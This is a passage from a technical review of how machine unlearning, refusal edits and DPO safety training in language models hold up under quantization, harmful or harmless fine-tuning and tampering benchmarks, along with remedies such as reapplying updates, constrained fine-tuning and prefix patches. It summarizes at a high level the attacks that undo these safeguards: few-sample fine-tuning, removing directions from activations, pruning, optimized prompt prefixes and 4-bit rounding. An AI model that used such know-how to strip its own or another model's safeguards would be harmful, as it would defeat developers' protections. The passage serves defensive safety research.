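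Mishra and Mehreen found that at 4 bits, essentially all the weights rounded to the same values. But their rounding step was 0.268, and most weights in such a model are far smaller. Rounding that coarsely would reduce nearly all of them to one or two values and ruin the model, so the result is a poor guide to working 4-bit models.

Models with similar weights can also behave differently. Before quantization, the original and unlearned models differed by only 0.00003 per weight on average, but only the original could recite the articles.

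Rounding to 4 bits does not always bring the text back. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Harry Potter test on Llama 2 7B. After ordinary full fine-tuning with either gradient difference or gradient ascent with a KL penalty, verbatim recall was zero both before and after 4-bit quantization. The quantized original scored 94.8. Both unlearned models still worked, with retain scores of 53.8 and 44.1, compared with 51.1 for the quantized original. Many of the paper's other unlearned models had forgotten little, so quantization had little to restore. The paper nevertheless presents its results as fitting the erasure account.

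Noise may explain the recoveries better. Rounding adds an error to every matrix, so an edited layer also receives altered inputs from the layers below, as it does after fine-tuning. Knowledge learned from many passages may survive these errors better than the small edit that suppresses it. One test would be to add random noise of the same size to an unlearned model, without rounding it, and see whether the model produces the old text again.

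### Larger edits and their cost

Concentrating an edit in fewer weights makes it less vulnerable to rounding. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1, every input is 1, and an edit has to raise an output by 2. It could raise 100 weights by 0.02 or 20 weights by 0.1. In the second version, every changed weight moves by exactly one step after rounding, so rounding adds no noise. But this version changes the output more on unrelated inputs. If those inputs are randomly 1 or −1, the output typically shifts by about 0.45, compared with 0.2 when the edit is spread over 100 weights.

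Simply raising the learning rate also increases the side effects, because doubling a weight change $D$ doubles $Dx$ for every input $x$, including those the model should handle as before. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this with SURE (saliency-based unlearning with a large learning rate), which uses ten times their usual learning rate but trains only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set.

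SURE cut the 4-bit recall score for NPO with retain training from 66.0 to zero, but it also cut the retain score from 53.2 to 43.2. For gradient difference, it cut recall from 17.9 to zero, but even before quantization it lowered that model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2 and on a test of general facts from 6.7 to zero. When the researchers used the high learning rate without selecting parts of the model, the models trained with three of the four methods that have a retain term lost nearly all the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

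Abitante and colleagues concentrated the edit using LoRA, which tolerates learning rates of 0.0001 or more, and merged the additions into the weights before rounding them. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, LoRA cut the 4-bit model's score on questions about the novels from 23.6 to zero and raised its retain score from 44.1 to 50.3. For NPO with a KL penalty, LoRA cut 4-bit verbatim recall from 38.7 to 17.0 but lowered the retain score from 48.5 to 42.0. How much a larger edit harms the retain score therefore depends on where the method puts the edit.

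Ranjan and colleagues' method, FOM-UL, trains the layers whose gradients are large on the forget set relative to the retain set. They report that its forgetting held up better than competing methods' after quantization to 8 and 4 bits. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, FOM-UL changed 5.6% of the updated weights by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 0.7% for gradient difference. But they also report that FOM-UL's median change was 1.18 times half a step, which would put at least 50% of the weights over that threshold. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the two cover different weights.

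*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports low recall of the novels and the news articles after 4-bit quantization.

### QUAIL and KUDA

QUAIL (quantization-aware unlearning) adds a penalty to gradient difference. With $z_k$ for the original model's score for word $k$ and $z'_k$ for the new one, the penalty averages

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_q}{2}-|z'_k-z_k|\right)$$

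over all $K$ words in the vocabulary. Mishra and Mehreen set $\Delta_q$ to 1, so the penalty disappears once every score has moved by at least 0.5. A score that moved from 3.0 to 3.2 would add 0.3.

The scores can move this far without any weight crossing a rounding boundary, contrary to what they argue, because many tiny weight changes can add up. With inputs of 1, for example, raising 5,000 weights by 0.0001 each raises a score by 0.5. The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Raising every score by 0.5 would satisfy it without changing any probability, so only the other parts of the objective train the model to forget.

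The results on the news articles don't support the paper's claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Ordinary gradient difference had a recall score of 0 before quantization and 24.4 after it. At 4 bits, the ten QUAIL settings scored between 24.2 and 37.0, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original model. In the setting highlighted in the paper, recall was already 26.1 before quantization and rose to 35.0 after it. Mishra and Mehreen report a better result on classifying tweets as true or false.

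KUDA (knowledge unlearning by deviating representation) did better, although its training objective doesn't include quantization. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first use noise and restoration, as ROME's developers did, to find the MLPs that contribute most to recalling facts. They then train only the output matrices in a few neighboring layers, turning activations on the forget set away from their original direction. To protect knowledge in the retain set, they project each update onto an approximate null space, as AlphaEdit does.

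Before quantization, KUDA lowered verbatim recall of the novels from 99.6 to 0.05, while the retain score fell from 67.0 to 62.0. The forgetting largely held at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. Training only a small number of matrices may have helped by concentrating the edit, but KUDA also uses a different objective from the weaker methods, so this result doesn't establish why the forgetting held.

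### Refusals after quantization

Ordinary safety training has been tested more directly, with mixed results. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized a Llama 2 7B chat model with AWQ and sampled its answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Attack success rose from 29.8% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. Most of the increase appeared at 8 bits, a precision that had barely affected unlearning. In a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, attack success rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits.

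*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found smaller effects in Qwen3 4B. The model complied with 14.7% of 300 harmful requests before quantization, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding. The increase with plain rounding is 13 answers, which could be chance. In Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit rounding raised compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of highly repetitive answers from 3% to 42%. The judge may have counted some of the repetitive answers as compliance.

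Accuracy after quantization is a poor substitute for a safety test. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy on one medical exam better than any other model at 4 bits, but its refusals of harmful medical requests dropped the most.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) cite earlier studies in which moderate quantization sometimes made models harder to jailbreak. In their own tests, quantization consistently reduced safety, especially in Korean and Arabic. They propose keeping the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and rounding the rest. A publisher could also keep the matrices containing a defensive edit at 16 bits, although anyone who downloads the full-precision model can still round all the weights.

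None of these studies quantized a model with a refusal edit such as ROSI or SPECTRA, or one with a backdoor removed. In the nearest test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about certain famous people. Training lowered its score on those questions from 76.4 to 25.7, but 4-bit quantization raised it to 47.3. On adversarial prompts, the score fell from 77.7 to 34.2 after training and rose to 66.9 after quantization. Quantization therefore greatly weakened this narrow, trained refusal.

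A rank-one refusal edit might survive quantization better. Suppose it changes every weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by a thousandth of a step. About 16,800 weights would cross a boundary, all pushing along the same refusal direction. By the calculation above, their combined push would be about 130 times as large as the random variation along that direction. Rounding errors elsewhere in the model could still weaken refusal by changing the edit's inputs or the way later layers respond. For a backdoor edit such as NEEDLE, rounding would also make the cancellation along the backdoor direction inexact, but those errors have no particular connection with the trigger.

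## Defensive edits compared with ordinary safety training

Nobody appears to have tested whether a direct refusal edit, such as ROSI or SPECTRA, lasts better than ordinary safety training when copies of one model go through the same later changes. The closest tests compare unlearning or detoxification with DPO, a common form of safety training. In these tests, some targeted methods lost more of their effect than DPO did, and others lost less.

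### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test applies the edit to one copy of a model and the safety training to another copy. If the starting models differ, their resistance to later training may also differ, regardless of which safeguard each received.

The two copies should also be equally safe before the later change. In a hypothetical example, an edit cuts harmful answers from 60% to 10%, safety training cuts them from 60% to 30%, and fine-tuning then raises both rates to 40%. Although the final rates match, the edited model's rate rose three times as much, and the edit lost 60% of its effect while safety training lost 33%.

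Both copies have to undergo the same later change, with the same data in the same format. The learning rate alone can determine whether a safeguard seems to last, as it did in Rosati and colleagues' tests of unlearning, so a fair test searches over settings and compares the worst results for each copy. The safeguards need equally careful tuning.

A limit on lost capability has to apply to both the safeguard and the attack. A safeguard that breaks the model can make it look safe, and an attack that breaks the model may produce answers that sound compliant but are useless. Casper and colleagues add that researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as steps, tokens or computing power, which makes studies hard to compare.

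### Unlearning beside preference training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, came closest to such a test. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU model, one they trained with NPO and a retain term, and one they trained with DPO. They trained the DPO model on questions that a GPT-4 model had written from the WMDP texts. The training favored refusing over answering correctly for hazardous questions, and answering for harmless ones.

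The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly and scored 58.1% on MMLU. To keep refusals from hiding knowledge, the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model considered most likely:

| Biosecurity accuracy | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 hazardous samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
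| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless biology samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After pruning selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| With an optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| *MMLU before any attack* | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Fine-tuning on five hazardous samples restored 94% of the lost accuracy in the RMU model, 81% in the DPO model and 51% in the NPO model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless samples restored all of it in all three models. Attacks that remove directions from the activations or add text to the prompt don't change the weights, so any knowledge they brought out must still have been in the model.

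Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as safety training does. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally durable. Compared with DPO, RMU held up worse against every attack listed, and NPO held up better. Only a test that reads answers from the activations of intermediate layers favored RMU over DPO (31.8% against 48.2%). RMU scrambles those activations, so this is weak evidence that it removed more knowledge.

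The objectives suggest one reason why NPO did better than DPO. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, DPO minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(\text{refusal})}{P_0(\text{refusal})}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(\text{answer})}{P_0(\text{answer})}\right)\right].$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 1% and the hazardous answer 40%. Training could raise the refusal to 50% and lower the answer to 20%, or raise the refusal to 10% and lower the answer to 4%. Both changes multiply the ratio of refusal to answer by 100, so the loss is the same, but the first model is five times as likely as the second to give the answer. NPO has no refusal term, so it can reduce its forget loss only by making the answer less likely.

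Łucki and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A simpler one is that they trained the NPO model at ten times the DPO model's learning rate, and for three passes through the data instead of two. They chose these settings after only a limited search, so a stronger DPO run might have lasted longer.

The comparison between RMU and DPO is less direct because the researchers fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text but the other two models on multiple-choice questions. They also used one fixed set of fine-tuning settings, and RMU reduced the model's general knowledge far less than DPO did.

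The DPO model is also a narrow example of safety training, because the researchers taught it to refuse only questions on the unlearned topic. Ordinary safety training covers many kinds of harm and uses far more varied data. The study therefore compares training objectives more than it compares a small edit with broad safety training.

### Rankings that change with the test

A larger comparison also found no stable ranking of methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve methods to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, again to suppress biosecurity knowledge. Three of them, including DPO, train the model to decline or to answer like a novice. The paper then retrained each resulting model on the forget set or fine-tuned it on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and classifying film reviews.

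Among methods without special protection against later training, gradient difference and NPO generally resisted relearning better than RMU, circuit breaking and DPO. The order could reverse after unrelated fine-tuning, when RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. DPO was the most durable of the refusal-based methods after unrelated fine-tuning, but not consistently after relearning.

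Łucki and colleagues found no such reversal, as NPO also withstood harmless samples better than RMU in their tests. But their harmless samples were about biology, and the two teams used different models. Harmless data close to the subject a model was trained to forget may affect a safeguard differently than arithmetic does.

The safeguards in this larger study also differed in how effective they were at the start. Fan and colleagues also had the models answer the hazardous questions in free text, and measured how often a reply implied the correct answer. The rate was 70% for the original model and, after unlearning, 2% for NPO, 16% for RMU and 24% for DPO. But the NPO model did much worse than the RMU model on instruction following and mathematics, and in one published example it answered with a repeated nonsense string. The DPO model's scores on both stayed close to the original's. Some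 of the NPO model's resistance may therefore come from damage to its ability to answer at all. Fan and colleagues suggest the same explanation for its resistance to jailbreaks.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, covered more kinds of attack. They tested eight unlearning methods and nine fine-tuned Llama 3 models, eight of which were meant to refuse harmful requests. Both groups faced the same eleven types of attack, but the researchers measured hazardous knowledge in the unlearned models and compliance with harmful requests in the fine-tuned ones. The scores therefore don't show whether unlearning or refusal training resists attack better.

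Attacks reversed much of the unlearning for most methods. Fine-tuning could undo leading methods within 16 steps. For seven of the methods, the most effective attack on the model's weights or activations raised biosecurity accuracy to between 57% and 71%, compared with 70% in the original model. TAR was the exception at 36%, but it had cut the model's conversation score from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10 before any attack.

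### Detoxified models after relearning

Detoxification trains a model not to produce insults and other abusive text, so it allows a comparison on behavior instead of knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with NPO, RMU, circuit breaking and its own method, REPO.

REPO and DPO can learn from the same data, in which each prompt has a toxic continuation and a harmless one. DPO makes the harmless continuation relatively more likely. REPO instead tries to make the model's activations the same for both. It trains a small classifier to tell, from each token's activations in the last layer, which kind of continuation the token came from. At the same time, it trains the model to make the classifier fail:

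$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha L_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)L_{\text{class}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error, which the classifier is trained to reduce. $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the last layer's activations, so if those activations matched exactly for toxic and harmless text, the predictions would match too.

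The researchers retrained each model on ten toxic samples and averaged three runs. An automatic scorer then estimated how likely readers were to find the output toxic. The table shows average scores before and after relearning, on prompts from a separate collection. The original scores were 0.513 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.486 for Gemma 2B. "Effect lost" is the share of the original reduction that relearning reversed:

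| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Effect lost | Gemma 2B | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 → 0.294 | 29% | 0.215 → 0.257 | 15% |
| DPO | 0.224 → 0.357 | 46% | 0.244 → 0.304 | 25% |
| NPO | 0.230 → 0.377 | 52% | 0.439 → 0.461 | 47% |
| RMU | 0.363 → 0.463 | 67% | 0.356 → 0.579 | 172% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 → 0.678 | 191% | 0.412 → 0.402 | −14% |

REPO ended with the lowest toxicity in both models, and DPO came second. DPO thus did better than NPO, the opposite of what Łucki and colleagues found for hazardous knowledge.

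Comparing only the increases in Gemma's toxicity can be misleading because the models started at different levels. Toxicity rose by 0.022 with NPO and 0.060 with DPO, but NPO had removed little toxicity to begin with. Circuit breaking lost none of its effect, yet the circuit-breaking model was still more toxic than the DPO model.

DPO's figures for Gemma may also contain an error, because they are identical to three decimal places after relearning on toxic samples and after relearning on harmless ones, in both collections of prompts. For GPT-2, relearning on harmless samples changed toxicity by no more than 0.018 with any method. The paper gives the number of harmless samples as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another.

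REPO's advantage over DPO is indirect evidence about defensive edits. In GPT-2, both methods could change every weight, so neither was a small edit. Sepahvand and colleagues also found that REPO changed the weights much more than DPO and NPO did, so stronger training may explain some of its durability. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because all the methods left Gemma's MMLU score within 1 percentage point of the original. But the researchers used only one group of relearning settings per model, and neither model had gone through safety training beforehand.

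### Safety training under a searched attack

*TamperBench* meets more of the conditions for a fair test, though it covers only safeguards based on refusal. Its main experiment tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, six were harmful fine-tuning, and one changed the model's activations instead of its weights.

For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a relative 10%. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

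Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, larger models did no better. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Without the limit on lost capability, some of these results would be misleading, because the search could push Qwen3 8B to a high harmfulness score while its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A model that weak might comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker.

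Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safety, though much less than harmful fine-tuning did. The Llama 3 8B chat model averaged 0.35 across the two harmless kinds and 0.85 across the harmful kinds. The 0.35 average comes from the worst acceptable runs in each search, so a typical customer's fine-tuning should do less damage.

The training that turns a base model into a chat model also didn't reliably make it harder to tamper with. After malicious tampering, Qwen3 chat models were generally less harmful than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter pair, average harmfulness was 0.76 for the chat model and 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions ended up more harmful, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. They refused about as often as the base models but gave higher-quality harmful answers. Chat training teaches many things besides safety, so this comparison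 can't isolate the effect of safety training.

### Hardened models

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attack. One used CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after malicious tampering at 0.85.

TAR did slightly better against the worst attack, lowering the worst score in *TamperBench* from 0.88 to 0.76. Tamirisa and colleagues had presented it in 2024 as the first method to withstand their rigorous tests. But the model with TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with about 45% without TAR. Some of this loss came from formatting, because the model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, but a more flexible grader raised the score only to 24%. The 10% limit applies to capability lost during the attack, so it doesn't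 count the capability the model had already lost from TAR.

The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves, each to three models. On the two already post-trained models, four of the defenses changed the average malicious score by no more than 0.04. One of the four, RSN-Tune, is the benchmark's closest defense to a targeted edit because it adjusts neurons that seem specific to safety. RSN-Tune showed no sign of lasting better than the broader defenses.

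Several of these defenses were designed for milder threats, so the researchers tested two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning the defenses for this attack helped. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base Llama 3 8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 in the Llama chat model. Tuning also reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases. But harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every setting under the full attack. A defense may help against a small amount of harmful data in a customer's dataset and still fail against a determined attacker.

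### Are edits more fragile, or are both shallow?

Most of the evidence that edits are more fragile comes from RMU. Fine-tuning on five hazardous samples or ten harmless ones reversed more of RMU's effect than of DPO's, and removing directions from the activations fully restored the original accuracy. Łucki and colleagues traced RMU's effect to 0.9% of the model's weights, compared with 2.4% for DPO. Later training may more easily disrupt a safeguard that depends on fewer weights.

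Edited facts often fade faster than original ones too, but original facts are a poor stand-in for safety training.

The results for NPO and REPO count against a general rule. NPO lasted better than DPO in Łucki and colleagues' tests, and REPO did too in its developers' tests. Both methods try to remove something specific, though they may change many weights. How well a defense lasts seems to depend at least as much on the objective and strength of the training as on whether the method counts as an edit.

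The view that defensive edits and ordinary safety training are both shallow has broader support. All of Łucki and colleagues' models recovered fully after enough harmless fine-tuning, and the *TamperBench* attacks overcame refusals in every model family tested. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning: suppressing a behavior, weakening the internal representations behind it, and truly forgetting. They argue that gradient ascent leaves most of these representations in place because it doesn't retrace the original training in reverse. DPO doesn't require the model to erase them either.

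Refusal may be hard to protect with either defensive edits or ordinary safety training. Casper and colleagues report that filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can produce a durable safeguard, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, doesn't. A model needs a great deal of text to learn a science, whereas a few examples may teach it to comply. If so, even a perfect refusal edit or perfect safety training would give little protection against harmful fine-tuning.

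Calling them equally shallow is still too strong. Fine-tuning on only five samples restored between 51% and 94% of the lost accuracy. Such differences could matter to a provider whose customers fine-tune lightly on harmless data, but they matter much less to the publisher of an open-weight model, because an attacker can train for longer.

### Where no ranking is possible

For refusal edits, the main missing evidence is a comparison with safety training after the model is later changed. The comparison of Steer2Edit with fine-tuning on refusals measured only how well each worked at first. ROSI's developers tested an edit added to a safety-trained model, which shows whether the edit helps but not how it compares with more safety training. DINM and NEEDLE have not been directly compared with safety training after a later change either.

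Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of their NPO and RMU models to 4 bits, and accuracy on hazardous questions stayed close to guessing, at 28% and 26% respectively. They didn't report the same test for DPO, so the comparison is incomplete for quantization too.

Researchers could compare refusal edits fairly with safety training by starting from an uncensored model. They could restore refusals in one copy with ROSI and in another with safety training, adjusting both until the copies refused the same share of direct and disguised harmful requests and answered harmless ones equally well. They could then try the same range of fine-tuning settings on both copies, in separate runs on harmless and harmful data.

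## Protecting or reapplying an edit during later training

Defensive edits and ordinary safety training don't reliably survive further training, but a developer who controls that training can reapply the edit afterwards, restrict what the training may change, or keep the safeguard outside the weights.

### How K-FADE computes its update

K-FADE (K-FAC for distribution erasure) is an unlearning method whose result a developer can save and use again. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, look for the weight change $\delta$ that makes the forget set least likely for a given disturbance to the retain set. They measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new predictions. For small changes it is about

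$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta,$$

where $G$ measures how sensitive predictions on the retain set are to each weight and each pair of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget objective, the best step is

$$\delta=\alpha\,\frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}G^{-1}g}}.$$

Every step then disturbs the retained predictions by about $\alpha^2/2$, whatever the gradient's size.

In an invented example with two weights, $g=(9,4)$ and $G$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Ordinary gradient ascent mostly changes the first weight, which strongly affects the model's behavior on the retained text. K-FADE's step is $\alpha(0.2,0.8)$, which mostly changes the second. For the same disturbance to behavior on the retained text, K-FADE raises the forget objective by $5\alpha$ and gradient ascent raises it by only about $3.6\alpha$.

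In a real model, $G$ would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights. K-FADE therefore uses K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which handles each matrix $W$ separately and needs only two much smaller matrices. $A$ averages $aa^{\top}$ over the inputs $a$ that $W$ receives on retained text, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The step for $W$ is then proportional to

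$$S^{-1}\,(\nabla_W)\,A^{-1},$$

where $\nabla_W$ is the part of $g$ that belongs to $W$. Up to scale, $A$ is the matrix $C$ that ROME inverts to keep an edited fact away from heavily used directions. $S$ adds similar protection on the output side.

McKinney and colleagues took eight such steps on Zephyr-7B, four with hazardous biology text and four with cybersecurity text, and changed only MLP matrices in layers 3 to 6. They compared the result with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to answer hazardous prompts with harmless, coherent text. The last column gives the divergence from the original model's predictions on ordinary instructions:

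| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

K-FADE suppressed about as much as the other methods and disturbed ordinary answers the least, but it still severely damaged answers on topics close to the target. For example, when asked how a virus enters a host cell, the edited model produced a string of brackets and the word "Ant".

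### Adding the update again

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each unlearned model on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set, for 200 steps with eight samples per step. Nearly all the biosecurity knowledge returned. Wikipedia text alone brought the RMU and ELM models back to their original scores. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia training best, but no method withstood training on related documents.

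Their remedy is to save the difference between the unlearned and original weights and add it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Reapplying the unlearning update lowered biosecurity accuracy again, even in a model that had trained directly on the forget set, and it worked much better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. The first unlearning had cut accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%. The paper shows the scores after fine-tuning and after the repair only in a bar chart, so it gives no exact figure for the second drop. McKinney and colleagues describe this drop as recovering some of the unlearning.

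The method uses task arithmetic, as RESTA does. It can work because adding the saved update $T$ to a matrix shifts the output for an input $z$ by $Tz$, however fine-tuning changed that matrix. As with edited facts, its effect may still weaken if earlier layers change the input.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that unlearning and fine-tuning move the weights in opposing directions, and attributes the loss of NPO's unlearning to this conflict. This is another reason to expect some success from adding the unlearning update again, which would push the weights back.

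The formula adds the update to a fine-tuned copy of the original model, so the repaired model contains the update once. If a provider instead fine-tunes the unlearned model and adds the update again, the weights may contain it almost twice, because fine-tuning can restore a behavior while barely reversing the edit. By the formula above, doubling the update $\delta$ roughly quadruples the disturbance to retained text. A provider can avoid this by keeping the original model private, fine-tuning that model, and adding the update last.

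The researchers who measured how steering edits persist suspect that reapplying one wouldn't work, because the recovered behavior may no longer depend on the old direction. If the K-FADE test followed the formula, it doesn't settle that question, because the model was fine-tuned without the update and nothing in that training would have pushed it to develop a way around the update.

*CATA* (2026) handles a series of deletion requests the same way. It computes each unlearning update from the same original model and stores it. When a new request arrives, it combines all the stored updates and adds the result to the original weights, so earlier updates don't have to survive later ones. *SAGE* (2026) corrects a finished update so that it disturbs retained behavior less. A provider could make this correction before storing the update.

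The evidence for reapplication is still narrow. McKinney and colleagues tested one learning rate and one length of training, and after reapplying the edit they measured only biosecurity accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether the customer's new skill survives. That skill would be most at risk for a customer building a biology assistant, because the edit targets text close to what the customer wants the model to learn.

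### Fine-tuning around the safeguard

Another option is to keep the training from disturbing the safeguard in the first place. Let $D$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix, and let the columns of $H$ be the inputs the matrix receives on a set of harmful prompts. If

$$DH=0,$$

the matrix's output on those prompts stays the same. If every trained matrix meets this condition, each layer also passes the same inputs to the next, so the model's answers to those prompts don't change at all. AlphaEdit uses the same idea to protect old facts from an edit, whereas here it protects refusals from later training. Kim and colleagues, the developers of WSR-Tune, list SaLoRA and GuardSpace among the methods that restrict LoRA in this way.

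The guarantee covers only the recorded prompts. The condition behind it is also hard to apply strictly. Harmful requests share grammar and vocabulary with other text, so requiring a weight change to leave the output unchanged for all their activations would leave little room for learning. WSR-Tune relaxes the condition by freezing only the coefficients in its new coordinates that matter most for refusal.

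Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune with plain fine-tuning on school mathematics, or on harder competition problems for the two Llama 3 models. Attack success is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Attack success, plain | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Task accuracy, plain | Task accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
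| Llama 2 13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

WSR-Tune helped the Llama 2 models most. It had little to improve in Qwen and Gemma, where attack success was already low after plain fine-tuning. Two other methods, AsFT and SafeDelta, made Llama 2 7B slightly safer than WSR-Tune did, with attack success between 5% and 6%, but the model's accuracy fell below 20%.

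Much of the benefit on Llama 2 7B came from choosing which weights to freeze. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates cut attack success to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Switching to the new coordinates lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The new coordinates helped far more in the comparison described earlier, where they more than halved the attack score.

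Attack success was 6.8% with 1% of the coefficients frozen and 6.9% with 10% frozen, so a very small part of the model may provide most of the protection. But Kim and colleagues also chose a learning rate for each method to balance safety and accuracy, and a lower learning rate can preserve safety by itself. Training in the new coordinates at the same learning rate with nothing frozen would help separate the effect of freezing from that of the learning rate.

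A developer can combine WSR-Tune with simpler precautions such as SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data. SafeInstr alone left Llama 2 13B with a 5.8% attack success rate. Adding WSR-Tune cut this to 2.9% and raised task accuracy from 46.6% to 48.6%.

All these figures come from models that had ordinary safety training and were then trained on harmless task data. None had a refusal edit such as ROSI. To protect such an edit, a developer would presumably have to compute the coordinates and choose the frozen coefficients after making it. Freezing whole edited layers is cruder, and it protected edited facts unevenly.

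### Keeping the patch outside the weights

Developers can also add a safeguard to the model's input and leave its weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) place 50 learned vectors before the vectors of the user's prompt, and the model processes them as if they were extra words. For Llama 2 7B, this patch has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

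The researchers first train the patch to reproduce a safer model's answers, then use DPO to train it to prefer those answers to the original model's unsafe ones. They need only the safer model's text, so that model can be a commercial one whose weights they can't see.

They compared the patch with LoRA on reducing toxic output:

| Method | Added parameters | Training time | Extra running time | Toxicity reduction |
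|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 24% | 73% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Prefix patch | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

The difference in running time is partly a matter of choice, because a developer can avoid LoRA's delay by merging its additions into the weights. The patch's small size is a firmer advantage. In a separate test on three models already quantized to 4 bits, patches brought attack success close to that of the safer models. But the researchers trained those patches on the quantized models, so the test doesn't show whether a patch made for the full-precision version would still work after quantization.

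Patches can also interfere with one another. On a set of difficult prompts, a toxicity patch lowered Llama 2's rate of toxic output from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with a patch for gender bias returned the rate to 100%. Training a second patch behind the first, with some toxicity examples mixed in, gave a rate of 83%. Continuing to train the same patch on both problems gave the best combined result, with a toxicity rate of 58% and nearly all the measured explicit gender bias removed. Arif and colleagues conclude that simply joining patches combines their effects, but the 83% result is evidence against this.

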